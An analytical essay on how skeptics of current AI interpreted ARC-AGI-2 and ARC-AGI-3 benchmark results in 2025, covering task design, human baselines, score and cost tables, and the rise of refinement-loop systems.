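# How skeptics read the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 results, 2025 to 2026

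## The ARC tests and the skeptics' claims at the start of 2025

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of tests with puzzles that ordinary people can solve but the AI systems of their day mostly cannot. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that grew out of a prize contest he started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small interactive games in March 2026.

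The best models scored close to zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at release, and critics who doubt that current AI can handle new problems cited those scores. Models then largely beat ARC-AGI-2 over about the next year and ARC-AGI-3 within about five months. If the early failures were evidence about AI, the later successes presumably are too, and how much weight each deserves depends on what the tests measure and exactly what the critics claimed.

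### The puzzles and what they are for

A task consists of a few pairs of grids. In every pair the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids run from one cell to 30 by 30, in up to ten colours, with about three demonstration pairs per task. ARC Prize stores them as lists of integers, one integer per colour, and accepts an answer only if every cell is right. An invented task, with 0 for an empty cell, gives the idea:

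```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
0 2 0     0 0 0       3 0 0     0 0 0       5 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 0 0       6 0 1  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0       0 0 4     3 0 4       0 0 0
```

Both demonstrations fit the rule "coloured cells fall to the bottom". In the test grid, the 5 and the 6 share a column, which neither demonstration shows. Most people would put the 5 on top of the 6, so that the rows of the answer read 0 0 0, 5 0 0 and 6 0 1. But the demonstrations also fit a rule under which the 5 falls to the bottom and covers the 6. Chollet originally allowed three attempts because of such ambiguities and because people make mistakes when they fill in a grid. The limit is now two attempts, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes one system for solving the tasks, again gives ambiguity as the reason.

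People prefer the stacked answer because they assume that solid things do not pass through one another. Developmental psychologists count this assumption as part of Core Knowledge, a small set of ideas that they think humans are born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry. Chollet tried to build puzzles that require only these ideas. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world, so training a model on most of the internet should help it little.

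The restriction follows from his view of intelligence. Skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, he argued, because developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, explains that in an ARC task the practice is the handful of demonstrations and the skill is the inferred rule.

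Chollet also addressed the familiar complaint that whenever a machine masters a task, AI's critics decide the task never needed intelligence. He replied that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to learn the game with general abilities, but poor evidence in a program built to play it. In his view, only a task that itself consists of picking up new skills could test intelligence in machines as well. ARC was his attempt at such a task, so on his own terms a high score has to be some evidence of intelligence. But he called his hopes for the test highly speculative, and said in advance that they might fail if ARC turned out to have weaknesses that "unintelligent shortcuts" could exploit.

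Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs.

A test of novelty also fails if the solver has seen the tasks. Of the 1,000 tasks in the first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, anyone can download 800: 400 easier ones for training and 400 for evaluation. A private set of 100 is used for the official competition, where entries run without internet access. That rules out commercial models, which customers can reach only through the companies' own servers. The organizers introduced a semi-private set for these models in mid-2024, also of 100 tasks. These tasks are unpublished, but they pass through the companies' servers during testing, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test, notes a small risk of leakage with sets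 of this kind. Each score on the private set also gave contestants a slight hint about what its tasks contain, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks over four competitions.

Cost appears next to accuracy for a related reason. Just as developers can raise a score with more training data, they can raise it with more computation at test time, by letting a system try a puzzle hundreds of times. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set a limit of $10,000 per run, and since the end of 2024 the organizers have required a cost figure with every score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found gaps in efficiency of more than a thousandfold between systems of similar accuracy. Still, dollars per task are only a stand-in, because the 2019 definition is mainly about practice and prior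 knowledge, with computation as a possible further measure.

### The o3 result of December 2024

For most of its history, ARC-AGI-1 looked like good evidence for the skeptics. The winner in 2020 scored 20% on the private set, and the record was still around 34% in early 2024, although by then, according to Chollet and colleagues, developers had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold. In the 2024 competition, competitors raised the best scores to about 55% with methods that adapt to each task at test time, for instance by briefly retraining a model on variations of the task's demonstrations.

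On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers). The organizers, ARC Prize, had tested a preview version on the semi-private set. Their *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 75.7% at a low-compute setting and 87.5% at a high-compute one. The low setting used six samples per task and the high setting 1,024. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took this to mean that the model tried each puzzle that many separate times and returned its most frequent answer. The high setting used about 172 times as much computation as the low one and scored about 12 percentage points higher.

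Estimates of o3's cost vary widely because OpenAI had not yet set a price for it. Mitchell reported $20 per task at the low setting. Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000 for the low and high settings, and ARC Prize's table, which now uses the price of a later model, lists $26 and $4,560. A person would do the same task for roughly $5. The amount of text o3 used is more certain, at about 335,000 tokens (word fragments) per task at the low setting and 57 million at the high one.

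The comparison between these scores and human performance was also less clear than it sounded. An earlier estimate of about 85% for the average person was based on parts of the easier training set. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's account that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He called the result a genuine breakthrough that computing power alone did not explain. In the same account, he said that he did not think o3 was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level general ability), that it still failed some very easy tasks, and that it might score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute.

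OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, and the 2019 paper had assumed that solvers would have those tasks. But nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much of the score came from it. This was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. He wrote that the test was legitimate by its own rules, but that viewers of the announcement could easily think o3 had attempted the puzzles without practice, as a person would. The experiment that would have settled the matter, he wrote, was missing. Chollet publicly agreed that results for a version without that training would have been valuable.

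The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one shown in December, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus took the failure to reproduce the December result as a reason to distrust the company's presentations. The lower score does not show that the December figures were wrong, because the model and the amount of computation both differed, but the public never got to examine the system that produced those figures.

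### Four claims and who held them

People who disagreed about o3 were often disagreeing about different things. At least four claims were in play:

1. Scaling up pretraining alone will not produce generalization. (Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)
2. Language models, even those trained to reason, cannot adapt to new problems.
3. Human-level general AI is not near.
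4. Progress needs explicit symbolic components, such as rules or programs that a computer can run and check, in addition to the patterns a neural network learns.

The o3 result counts most directly against claim 2. It does not refute claim 1 and arguably supports it, since pretraining alone had taken models only to about 5%, and the jump came with a model that had further training and used far more computation per answer. The result is relevant to claim 3 only for someone who thinks that progress on these puzzles tracks progress in general. Judging whether it bears on claim 4 requires knowing how o3 works internally, which OpenAI did not disclose.

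Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, held all four claims in some form. The day after the announcement, he called the best results, including the ARC score, "truly impressive" in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He then argued that nothing in the presentation had addressed the problem he had been writing about for 26 years: neural networks generalize better to cases that resemble their training data than to cases that do not. He pointed out that developers can manufacture practice examples in advance for mathematics, coding and IQ-style puzzles, and that OpenAI had shown little else. His version of claim 2 was narrower than the claim as worded, since he allowed that o3 might prove reliable on some kinds of problem.

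Claims 1 and 3 appear in an essay Marcus wrote for Fortune two months later, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He wrote that pure scaling had not worked, that extra computation at test time was probably not enough to make up for it, and that AGI looked increasingly unlikely in the near term. He has said that he does not rule out AGI for good. On claim 4, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes his view as a call for a hybrid, in which what a network learns from data works together with parts that combine according to systematic rules.

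Mitchell's position is harder to place on the list because she put it as a question. She found o3's performance "quite amazing" and wanted to know whether the model had reached its answers through abstractions that would carry over to other cases. As an example of skill that didn't carry over, she cited an AI that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She suggested testing o3 on variants of the tasks it had solved, and on the same concepts outside ARC. Her doubt is close to claim 2, and she described the evidence that would resolve it. She had also called the high-compute run "brute force" on social media, and in the same post she withdrew the phrase as inexact. The post contains no forecast about AGI and no argument for symbolic components.

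Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI timelines are a constant subject, was the most definite about dates. In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, published in April 2025, she gave the weakness of frontier models on the ARC tests as the first reason for the forecast in the title. Her *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes claim 2, that current systems are brittle and fail on novel problems. She argued claim 1 at length in November 2025 in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, where she put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

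In May 2025, before any system had scored high on ARC-AGI-2, Bouchard also wrote in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that failing the test shows a system is not AGI, but passing it would not show that a system is. Marcus had said much the same about ARC-AGI-1, that passing might be necessary for AGI but was certainly not sufficient. The logic is sound, but meeting a necessary condition still removes one reason for thinking a system falls short, so a pass must count for something to anyone who treats a failure as important.

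The makers of the tests, Chollet, Knoop and Greg Kamradt, who helps run the Foundation, agreed with the skeptics on claim 1. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's account of the o3 result that training bigger models of the 2019–2023 kind on more data was not enough. They disagreed with the skeptics on claim 2. Chollet had accepted that claim for earlier language models, which he described as storing a huge number of small programs and fetching whichever one fits the prompt. He now said that o3 could recombine such programs into new ones and so adapt to tasks that were new to it. He gave no date for AGI, but said it will have arrived when nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

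Chollet's position on claim 4 is more complicated. In 2019 he had expected a successful solver to search through programs in a purpose-built language, with Core Knowledge coded in by hand. He thought o3 worked similarly, but searched through chains of reasoning in ordinary English, guided by the language model. He saw two drawbacks to using English, which were that a computer cannot run an English "program" to see whether it works, and that the method relies on examples of reasoning that people have written. He was guessing, because o3's design was secret. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that o3 might be just a single language model producing text. If Lambert was right, o3 achieved its score with less of the machinery Chollet favoured than Chollet supposed, and the score supports claim 4 less.

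When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025, it still regarded systems like o3-preview as a breakthrough. ARC Prize (2025) described them as having gone from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than use stored knowledge. It added that they were highly inefficient and needed a lot of human supervision in training to adapt to new domains, and that AGI still required new ideas.

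## March to June 2025: reasoning models score near zero on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before OpenAI announced o3. They first aimed to repair faults in the original test, especially its vulnerability to brute-force search. By the launch in March 2025, they had also studied where reasoning models go wrong and written new tasks that targeted those weaknesses, so they expected low scores.

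### What makes the new tasks harder

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its grids tend to be larger and hold more objects. A task usually combines several ideas, whereas many ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed only one, such as "objects fall down".

ARC Prize (2025) found that reasoning models had trouble with symbols, meaning shapes that stand for something else. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. On such tasks the models checked for symmetry and tried mirror images, but did not treat the shapes as having a meaning. They also had trouble when several rules applied at once. In another task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape. The models could reliably find and apply rules when a task had only one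 or very few.

Other tasks have a rule that changes with context. For example, the solver may have to stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outlines. In some tasks, each step depends on the one before. Each object's position may depend on where the last one landed, so the solver has to work through the whole sequence to find the final grid.

ARC Prize tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve by removing every task solved by any 2020 contest entry from the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets. The filter seems to have worked. Chollet and colleagues tested Icecuber, the search program that won that contest, and its score fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

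### Why there are two human scores

ARC Prize tested people on candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2, which it had never done itself for the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The 407 participants worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Each received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. Chollet and colleagues report that participants tried 1,417 tasks, with about nine or ten people attempting each. Successful attempts typically took a little over two minutes. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles was clearly related to success, which the designers took as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving.

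ARC Prize included a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The 100% figure, which ARC Prize credits to a "human panel", comes from this rule. The 60% figure is the average individual score. In the technical report two months later, that average is 66%, with no explanation for the change.

The 100% figure is easy to misread. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that a panel of ten experts had solved everything, but the participants were members of the public and nobody had to solve the whole test. The rule for selecting tasks is also fairly lenient. If nine people try a task that only 30% of the population can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is about 80%. A test made of such tasks would still have a panel score of 100%.

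The average is biased in the other direction. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a participant looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. Someone trying to earn as many $5 rewards as possible in 90 minutes had good reason to skip a hard puzzle, and the skip counted as a failure. People would probably have scored above 60% if they had worked on every task until they reached an answer.

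Most of the argument about the panel came later. In January 2026, in a discussion under *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Greg Colbourn objected that the 100% figure combines the performance of 400 people, and suggested that a fair comparison would pool the AI systems too. David Mathers had tried one of the puzzles ARC Prize used at the launch to illustrate symbols, could not solve it in a few minutes, and concluded that a general intelligence need not be able to solve every ARC puzzle. Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote the post, admitted that she had missed one of the puzzle's rules herself.

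These objections to the 100% figure are fair but make little difference to the results of spring 2025. Chollet and colleagues list seven AI systems in their May report. Even if no two had solved the same task, together they would have solved only about 14% of the test.

### The scores

The table shows some of the results that ARC Prize published in these months, in percent. The figures come from tests on tasks that ARC Prize had not published, except for the estimate for o3-preview and the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1, which comes from public tasks.

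| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2 | 60 | March |
| GPT-4.5, a plain language model | 10.3 | 0.0 | March |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7 | about 4 (estimate) | March |
| o3, low | 41 | 1.9 | April |
| o3, medium | 53 | 2.9 | April |
| o4-mini, medium | 42 | 2.3 | April |
| o3-mini, high | 34.5 | 3.0 | May |
| Icecuber, the 2020 search program | 17.0 | 1.6 | May |
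| o3, high | 60.8 | 6.5 | June |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 35.7 | 8.6 | June |

The early 4% score for o3-preview was a projection. ARC Prize used tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1 to estimate how the December model would do on the new test. By the same method, it thought the high-compute version might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (April 22, 2025) reports the first direct measurements of the o3 version available to customers. OpenAI had told the testers that this version, unlike the preview, was not directly trained on ARC tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, most runs timed out or gave no answer. o3 answered 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one right (6%), while o4-mini answered 11 and got about two right (18%). ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard because the answers that came back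 first were also the most accurate, so the few finished tasks were probably the easy ones.

The finished runs also involve very small numbers. The set has 120 tasks, so each is worth about 0.8 percentage points, and a score of 2.9% means three or four solved tasks. Chollet and colleagues wrote in May that they do not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can get that far on superficial patterns that happen to fit. Icecuber, a then five-year-old system that searches through possible programs and contains no language model, solved about two tasks. By this standard, nobody could tell in April whether o3 was better than Icecuber at ARC-AGI-2.

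In June, ARC Prize reported a few scores above the threshold in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 8.6%, or about ten tasks, and o3-high, o4-mini-high and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored around 6%. ARC Prize linked the earlier timeouts to its software, which waited for each complete answer in a single request. These requests often timed out before the models finished long reasoning. So the missing results from April were at least partly due to a technical fault, and offered little evidence about whether the models could solve the puzzles.

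### What ARC Prize concluded

At the launch, ARC Prize wrote that its tests expose gaps in ability that scaling up does not automatically close. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage on his blog and credited it to Greg Kamradt.

The evidence that more pretraining would not close the gap was good, since GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored zero. The evidence was weaker for test-time computation. Going from o3-low to o3-medium doubled the cost per task and gained about one task, which is within the noise. But ARC Prize itself projected that o3-preview's score could rise from 4% to as much as 20% with enough computation. ARC Prize argued that unlimited search could eventually solve any ARC test, but that this would not count as intelligence. With that qualification, the claim becomes that scaling will not close the gap at a reasonable cost. This is easier to defend,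 but it depends on prices, which can change quickly.

By June ARC Prize was more confident, writing, "We can now very confidently say: we still need new ideas for AGI!" It said the uniformly poor ARC-AGI-2 scores strongly suggested that all the leading reasoning models share limitations. It also cited the scores against what it described as a new belief in the industry, that giving models ever more time to think would lead to AGI.

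The scores support less than that. When every system fails nearly every task, the results give almost no information about why. The systems could share a flaw, or they could all be too weak for a hard test. ARC Prize also called the test "completely unsolved", with "common and complete failure", in the same post that lists four scores above its own noise threshold. It may have added some of these scores after writing the text, which refers to OpenAI's o3-pro as upcoming even though the table includes a score for it.

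It is also unclear what would count as a new idea. ARC Prize thought the most promising ideas combined deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that solve a task. But it already placed o3 in this category, though nearer the deep-learning end. If o3 contained a new idea, almost any later model that did well could be described as containing another, and the June claim would be hard to refute.

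### How skeptics used the scores

The best-known skeptics made little use of the new numbers. Marcus responded to the April results within a day, but only in a post that questioned the December demonstration and did not mention ARC-AGI-2. He relied on Knoop's statement that fewer than half of the tasks at the high setting had returned any result. When ARC Prize later completed those runs, o3-high scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, still well below the preview's score. The 2.9% score on ARC-AGI-2 would have given much stronger support to the claim that language models cannot adapt to new problems. Mitchell had asked in December for tests of whether o3's skill would carry over to other cases, but she published no newsletter post with a title about ARC-AGI-2 between the launch and the end of June.

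Data Phoenix's newsletter article *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* concluded that models generalize at best within one type of task. It argued that people can take either test with little preparation, whereas a model's skill at ARC-AGI-1 carries over to ARC-AGI-2 barely or not at all. The average person's score fell from 64% on the first test to 60% on the second, while o3-preview's fell from 76% to an estimated 4%. But the human averages come from different groups under different conditions, and the designers had kept only tasks that people could solve while adding tasks of the kinds that models fail.

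Yarrow Bouchard made the most use of the scores. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West had replied to her forecast about 2030 with a chart showing the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about four times in two years, and had asked which benchmarks show slower progress. On April 7 she offered ARC-AGI-2. She listed GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini-high, all with scores of 0.0%, and wrote that a chart of the GPT models "would mostly just be a flat line". She noted that o3-low and o1-pro had scored above zero and called this interesting. She concluded that she did not see how anyone could use these results to draw a trendline of models heading rapidly toward AGI.

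Only two of the seven models, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini-high, appear in ARC Prize's launch table. For the other five, Bouchard presumably relied on the general statement that plain language models score 0%, which is very likely true of them. Six of the seven are plain language models, and developers greatly scaled up pretraining between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, so the flat line is good evidence that scaling up pretraining alone does not produce this ability.

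It is much weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the only one on the list is o3-mini-high. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3.0% for that model in May, the same as for o3-medium, although the two are more than 18 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. Scores near the bottom of a harder test can therefore stay flat even while models make steady progress that shows clearly on an easier one.

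West replied on April 8 that exponential growth looks like a line that stays near zero and then rises. West calculated that going from 0.8% for o1-low to 4% for o3-low in about a year would be roughly two doublings, but called a forecast from so few points "a cursed endeavor". The evidence for a forecast was indeed thin, since the rise amounts to one task becoming about five, and the second figure was a projection. Bouchard answered that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has also doubled their consumption, and that the important question is whether the growth continues. She agreed that she had not thought through her comparison with Moore's law, and restated her view as a claim that progress was too slow for an intelligence explosion within anything like five years.

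Another commenter suggested that the models might not have learned to solve this kind of puzzle yet, and that scores could jump within a generation or two, as they had on many earlier benchmarks. The way ARC Prize grades answers makes such a jump plausible. Suppose a task takes six steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve 1.6% of such tasks. At 80% per step it will solve 26%, and at 95% it will solve 74%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but steady improvement on the parts of a task can leave the score nearly flat for a long time and then raise it steeply.

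A commenter called calebp raised a different objection, that people often select benchmarks to be hard for current models, so a lack of progress a few weeks after release means very little. Bouchard replied that the timing should not matter, because a model that generalizes well should do well on a new test whether the model was released before or after it. If developers have to train a model specially for the puzzles, she said, that shows a failure to generalize. This is a good argument about the models of April 2025, but it does not address how fast their successors would improve, which her forecast depended on.

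In the same exchange, Bouchard wrote that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress toward AGI, and that the lack of one over the next several years would show that progress was slow or absent.

She was firmer on May 1 in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. She called the April results "clear evidence" that the best models have far less than human-level general intelligence, and "conclusive disconfirmation" of the economist Tyler Cowen's announcement that o3 was AGI. Of the writers who discussed the scores in these months, she came closest to claiming vindication. She compared o3 with the average person's 60% rather than the panel's 100%, which was the fairer choice. The result does count against Cowen's claim, at least for anyone who thinks an AGI should be able to solve puzzles that most people can.

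She also cited "slow (or non-existent) progress" on problems like these as strong enough evidence against AGI in the very near term. The test was five weeks old at the time. Her other examples included o4-mini's failure at hangman, where it told her the word had no B and later revealed the word as "butterfly". West tried the game and reported that it worked fine.

Bouchard recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, and later that of ARC-AGI-3, as the best measure she knew of progress toward AGI. She had no idea how long the test would last, but suspected that the deadline for at least one prominent prediction of AGI would pass first, such as Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2025. In a footnote she wrote that she would not "be at all surprised" if the top score were still below 60% on January 1, 2026. She was right, as the top score was six points below that threshold, but the forecast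 was loose. She gave no probability, and a top score of 59% would have fitted the forecast as well as one of 3%, although 59% would have meant a roughly twentyfold rise in eight months from the o3 score in her title.

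## July to December 2025: the first rises and the refinement systems

Ten weeks after Bouchard wrote that footnote, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a reasoning model that scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On July 10, Future Timeline's *Grok 4 brings ARC-AGI breakthrough closer* (2025) reported that the model had doubled the previous record. The previous record was 8.6%, held by Claude Opus 4, so the score had slightly less than doubled. By mid-December the best score was 54.2%.

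### The scores and what they cost

| System | Month (2025) | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July | 16.0 | $2.17 |
| GPT-5, high | August | 9.9 | $0.73 |
| Eric Pang's system, using Grok 4 | September | 26.0 | $3.97 |
| NVARC, the competition winner | November | 24.0 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, high | November | 17.6 | $1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November | 31.1 | $0.81 |
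| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | November | 45.1 | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning | November | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | December | 54 | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, extra high | December | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high | December | 54.2 | $15.72 |

NVARC's score comes from the competition's private set and the others from the semi-private set, so a difference of a few points between NVARC and another system means little. ARC Prize (2025) confirms the scores of NVARC, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq in its review of the year. The September figures come from Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), which copied them from the leaderboard. The price for Deep Think is a provisional estimate that the testers based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro, according to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

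Grok 4 reached the range that ARC Prize had projected in March for high-compute o3-preview, but for about two dollars per task instead of thousands. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored three times as high for slightly less per task. By the end of the year, the claim that scaling would not close the gap at a reasonable cost was much less convincing. It is harder to say whether scaling narrowed the gap, because the companies disclosed little about how they trained these models. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, OpenAI said only that it had made improvements across the board, "including in pretraining".

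The steepest rise came in November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro together with results for Deep Think, a version that reasons for much longer. Until then the best plain commercial model had been GPT-5.1, at 17.6%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* called the gap "just ridiculous". A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), inferred that Google had made a major breakthrough that OpenAI and Anthropic presumably lacked, because those two companies' latest models had improved by similar amounts, both smaller than Google's.

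The inference did not hold up for long. Claude Opus 4.5 passed Gemini 3 Pro within weeks, and GPT-5.2 then passed Deep Think. If Google had a special method, its rivals either had it too or did not need it. In April, a commenter on Bouchard's forecast had suggested that scores might jump within a generation or two of models, and they roughly did.

### Marcus on GPT-5

Marcus had not used ARC-AGI-2 in his case in the spring, but in August he cited it in two posts about GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he granted that the model showed good progress on many fronts but called it "still part of the pack", citing Grok 4's higher score on ARC-AGI-2 as an example. He also complained that OpenAI had left this comparison out of its presentation, which he thought made the event look like marketing.

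A few days later, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that the new model was barely better than Grok 4 and "actually worse" on ARC-AGI-2. He argued that companies had tried dozens of times to build the kind of model people expected GPT-5 to be, that all had run into the same failure to generalize beyond the training data, and that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI". He asked for a chance for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

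The number Marcus cited was correct. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* also puts Grok 4 ahead on ARC-AGI-2, with about 16% to GPT-5's 9.9%, a difference of about seven tasks out of 120. On ARC-AGI-1 the two were nearly level, with Grok 4 at about 68% and GPT-5 at 65.7%. GPT-5 cost half as much or less on both tests. Marcus did not mention these prices, though he called GPT-5's pricing good in general.

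The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI no longer had a clear lead. It also supports his view that GPT-5 was no giant leap, since OpenAI's o3 had already reached 6.5% in June. His complaint about the presentation looks fair too, especially since OpenAI put ARC-AGI-2 in the opening table of its December announcement of GPT-5.2, which had the highest score of any plain model at the time.

The same comparison counts against the claim about generalization. Grok 4 was also a large language model trained to reason, and its score was nearly double the best score of June and more than five times o3's April result, which Bouchard had called clear evidence. A reader needs to know how the best score has changed to judge whether such models are getting better at unfamiliar puzzles, and a ranking of two models leaves that out. Marcus compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 without saying how much Grok 4 had improved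 on earlier scores.

But he relied little on this one number. His main evidence for the wider claim was GPT-5's mistakes in chess and in reading images, and a new study from Arizona State University, which found that step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in the training data. As with o3, a rise in the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4 is compatible with his claim about pure scaling, because both had further training in reasoning, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that models of this type were stuck.

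### How a refinement loop works

In September, two individuals, Eric Pang and Jeremy Berman, held the top two scores on the leaderboard. Both had written software that makes an existing model repeatedly propose, check and revise a solution to each puzzle, rather than training a large model themselves. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop and named 2025 the year of the refinement loop.

The invented puzzle from the beginning, in which coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid, can show how such a loop runs:

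1. The language model reads the two demonstrations and writes a short program. Suppose that its first attempt moves every coloured cell down one row.
2. The software runs this program on the demonstrations and compares the results with the correct outputs, cell by cell:

```
Demonstration 1      Program's output      Correct output
0 2 0                0 0 0                 0 0 0
0 0 0                0 2 0                 0 0 0
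0 0 0                0 0 0                 0 2 0
```

3. The software returns the program to the model with a list of the errors. The 2 has stopped one row too early. In the other demonstration the 3 has done the same, and the 4, which was already at the bottom, has left the grid.
4. The model revises the program so that every coloured cell goes to the bottom row of its column. The new version reproduces both demonstrations, and the loop stops.
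5. The software runs the finished program on the test grid and stores the answer. It then repeats the whole process several times from the start and submits the most common answers.

The vote in the last step matters because more than one program can fit the demonstrations. In the test grid, the program from step 4 sends the 5 and the 6 to the same cell, where the one it writes last erases the other. A different run might produce a program that stacks them. Both programs are perfect on the demonstrations, so the loop has no errors left to correct. If most runs stack the cells, the vote yields the right answer because the model tends to write programs in which solid things do not pass through each other. The model supplies the ideas, and the software makes it retry and checks its programs.

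Pang's system works in Python, roughly as above. It also saves useful pieces of code in a library to help with later puzzles. Berman's system writes its "programs" as English instructions. Chollet had considered o3's use of English a drawback, but Berman's results suggest that a system can succeed despite it.

Every refinement loop needs a way to check its attempts, which ARC tasks provide by including the correct output with each demonstration. Many problems outside such tests provide no ready-made check, so a skeptic can fairly point out that the method may not carry over to them. ARC Prize itself described a similar limit, writing that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the area and the task provides feedback that a program can verify.

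### Poetiq, and whether the credit belongs to the scaffold

The best-known refinement system came from Poetiq, a startup. Its software has a commercial model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, has the model fix the errors, and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize tested it with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% alone at $0.81 per task and 54% with Poetiq's software at about $31 per task. Deep Think scored 45% and cost an estimated more than twice as much. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

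TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) took the result as a sign that progress was now coming from software that checks and refines a model's answers. On this reading, the gains of late 2025 came from the scaffold (the software around the model) and are weak evidence of what language models can do. A skeptic could still claim that such models cannot adapt to new problems, and add that engineers had built a system that adapts for them. The results give this reading some support, since adding Poetiq's software raised the score by 23 points without changing the model's internal weights.

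Another objection was that the software is specific to ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) quotes Poetiq's reply that the puzzle solver is specialized, but the larger system that produced it is meant for general use. That may be true, but scores on ARC puzzles cannot show whether the larger system works on other kinds of tasks.

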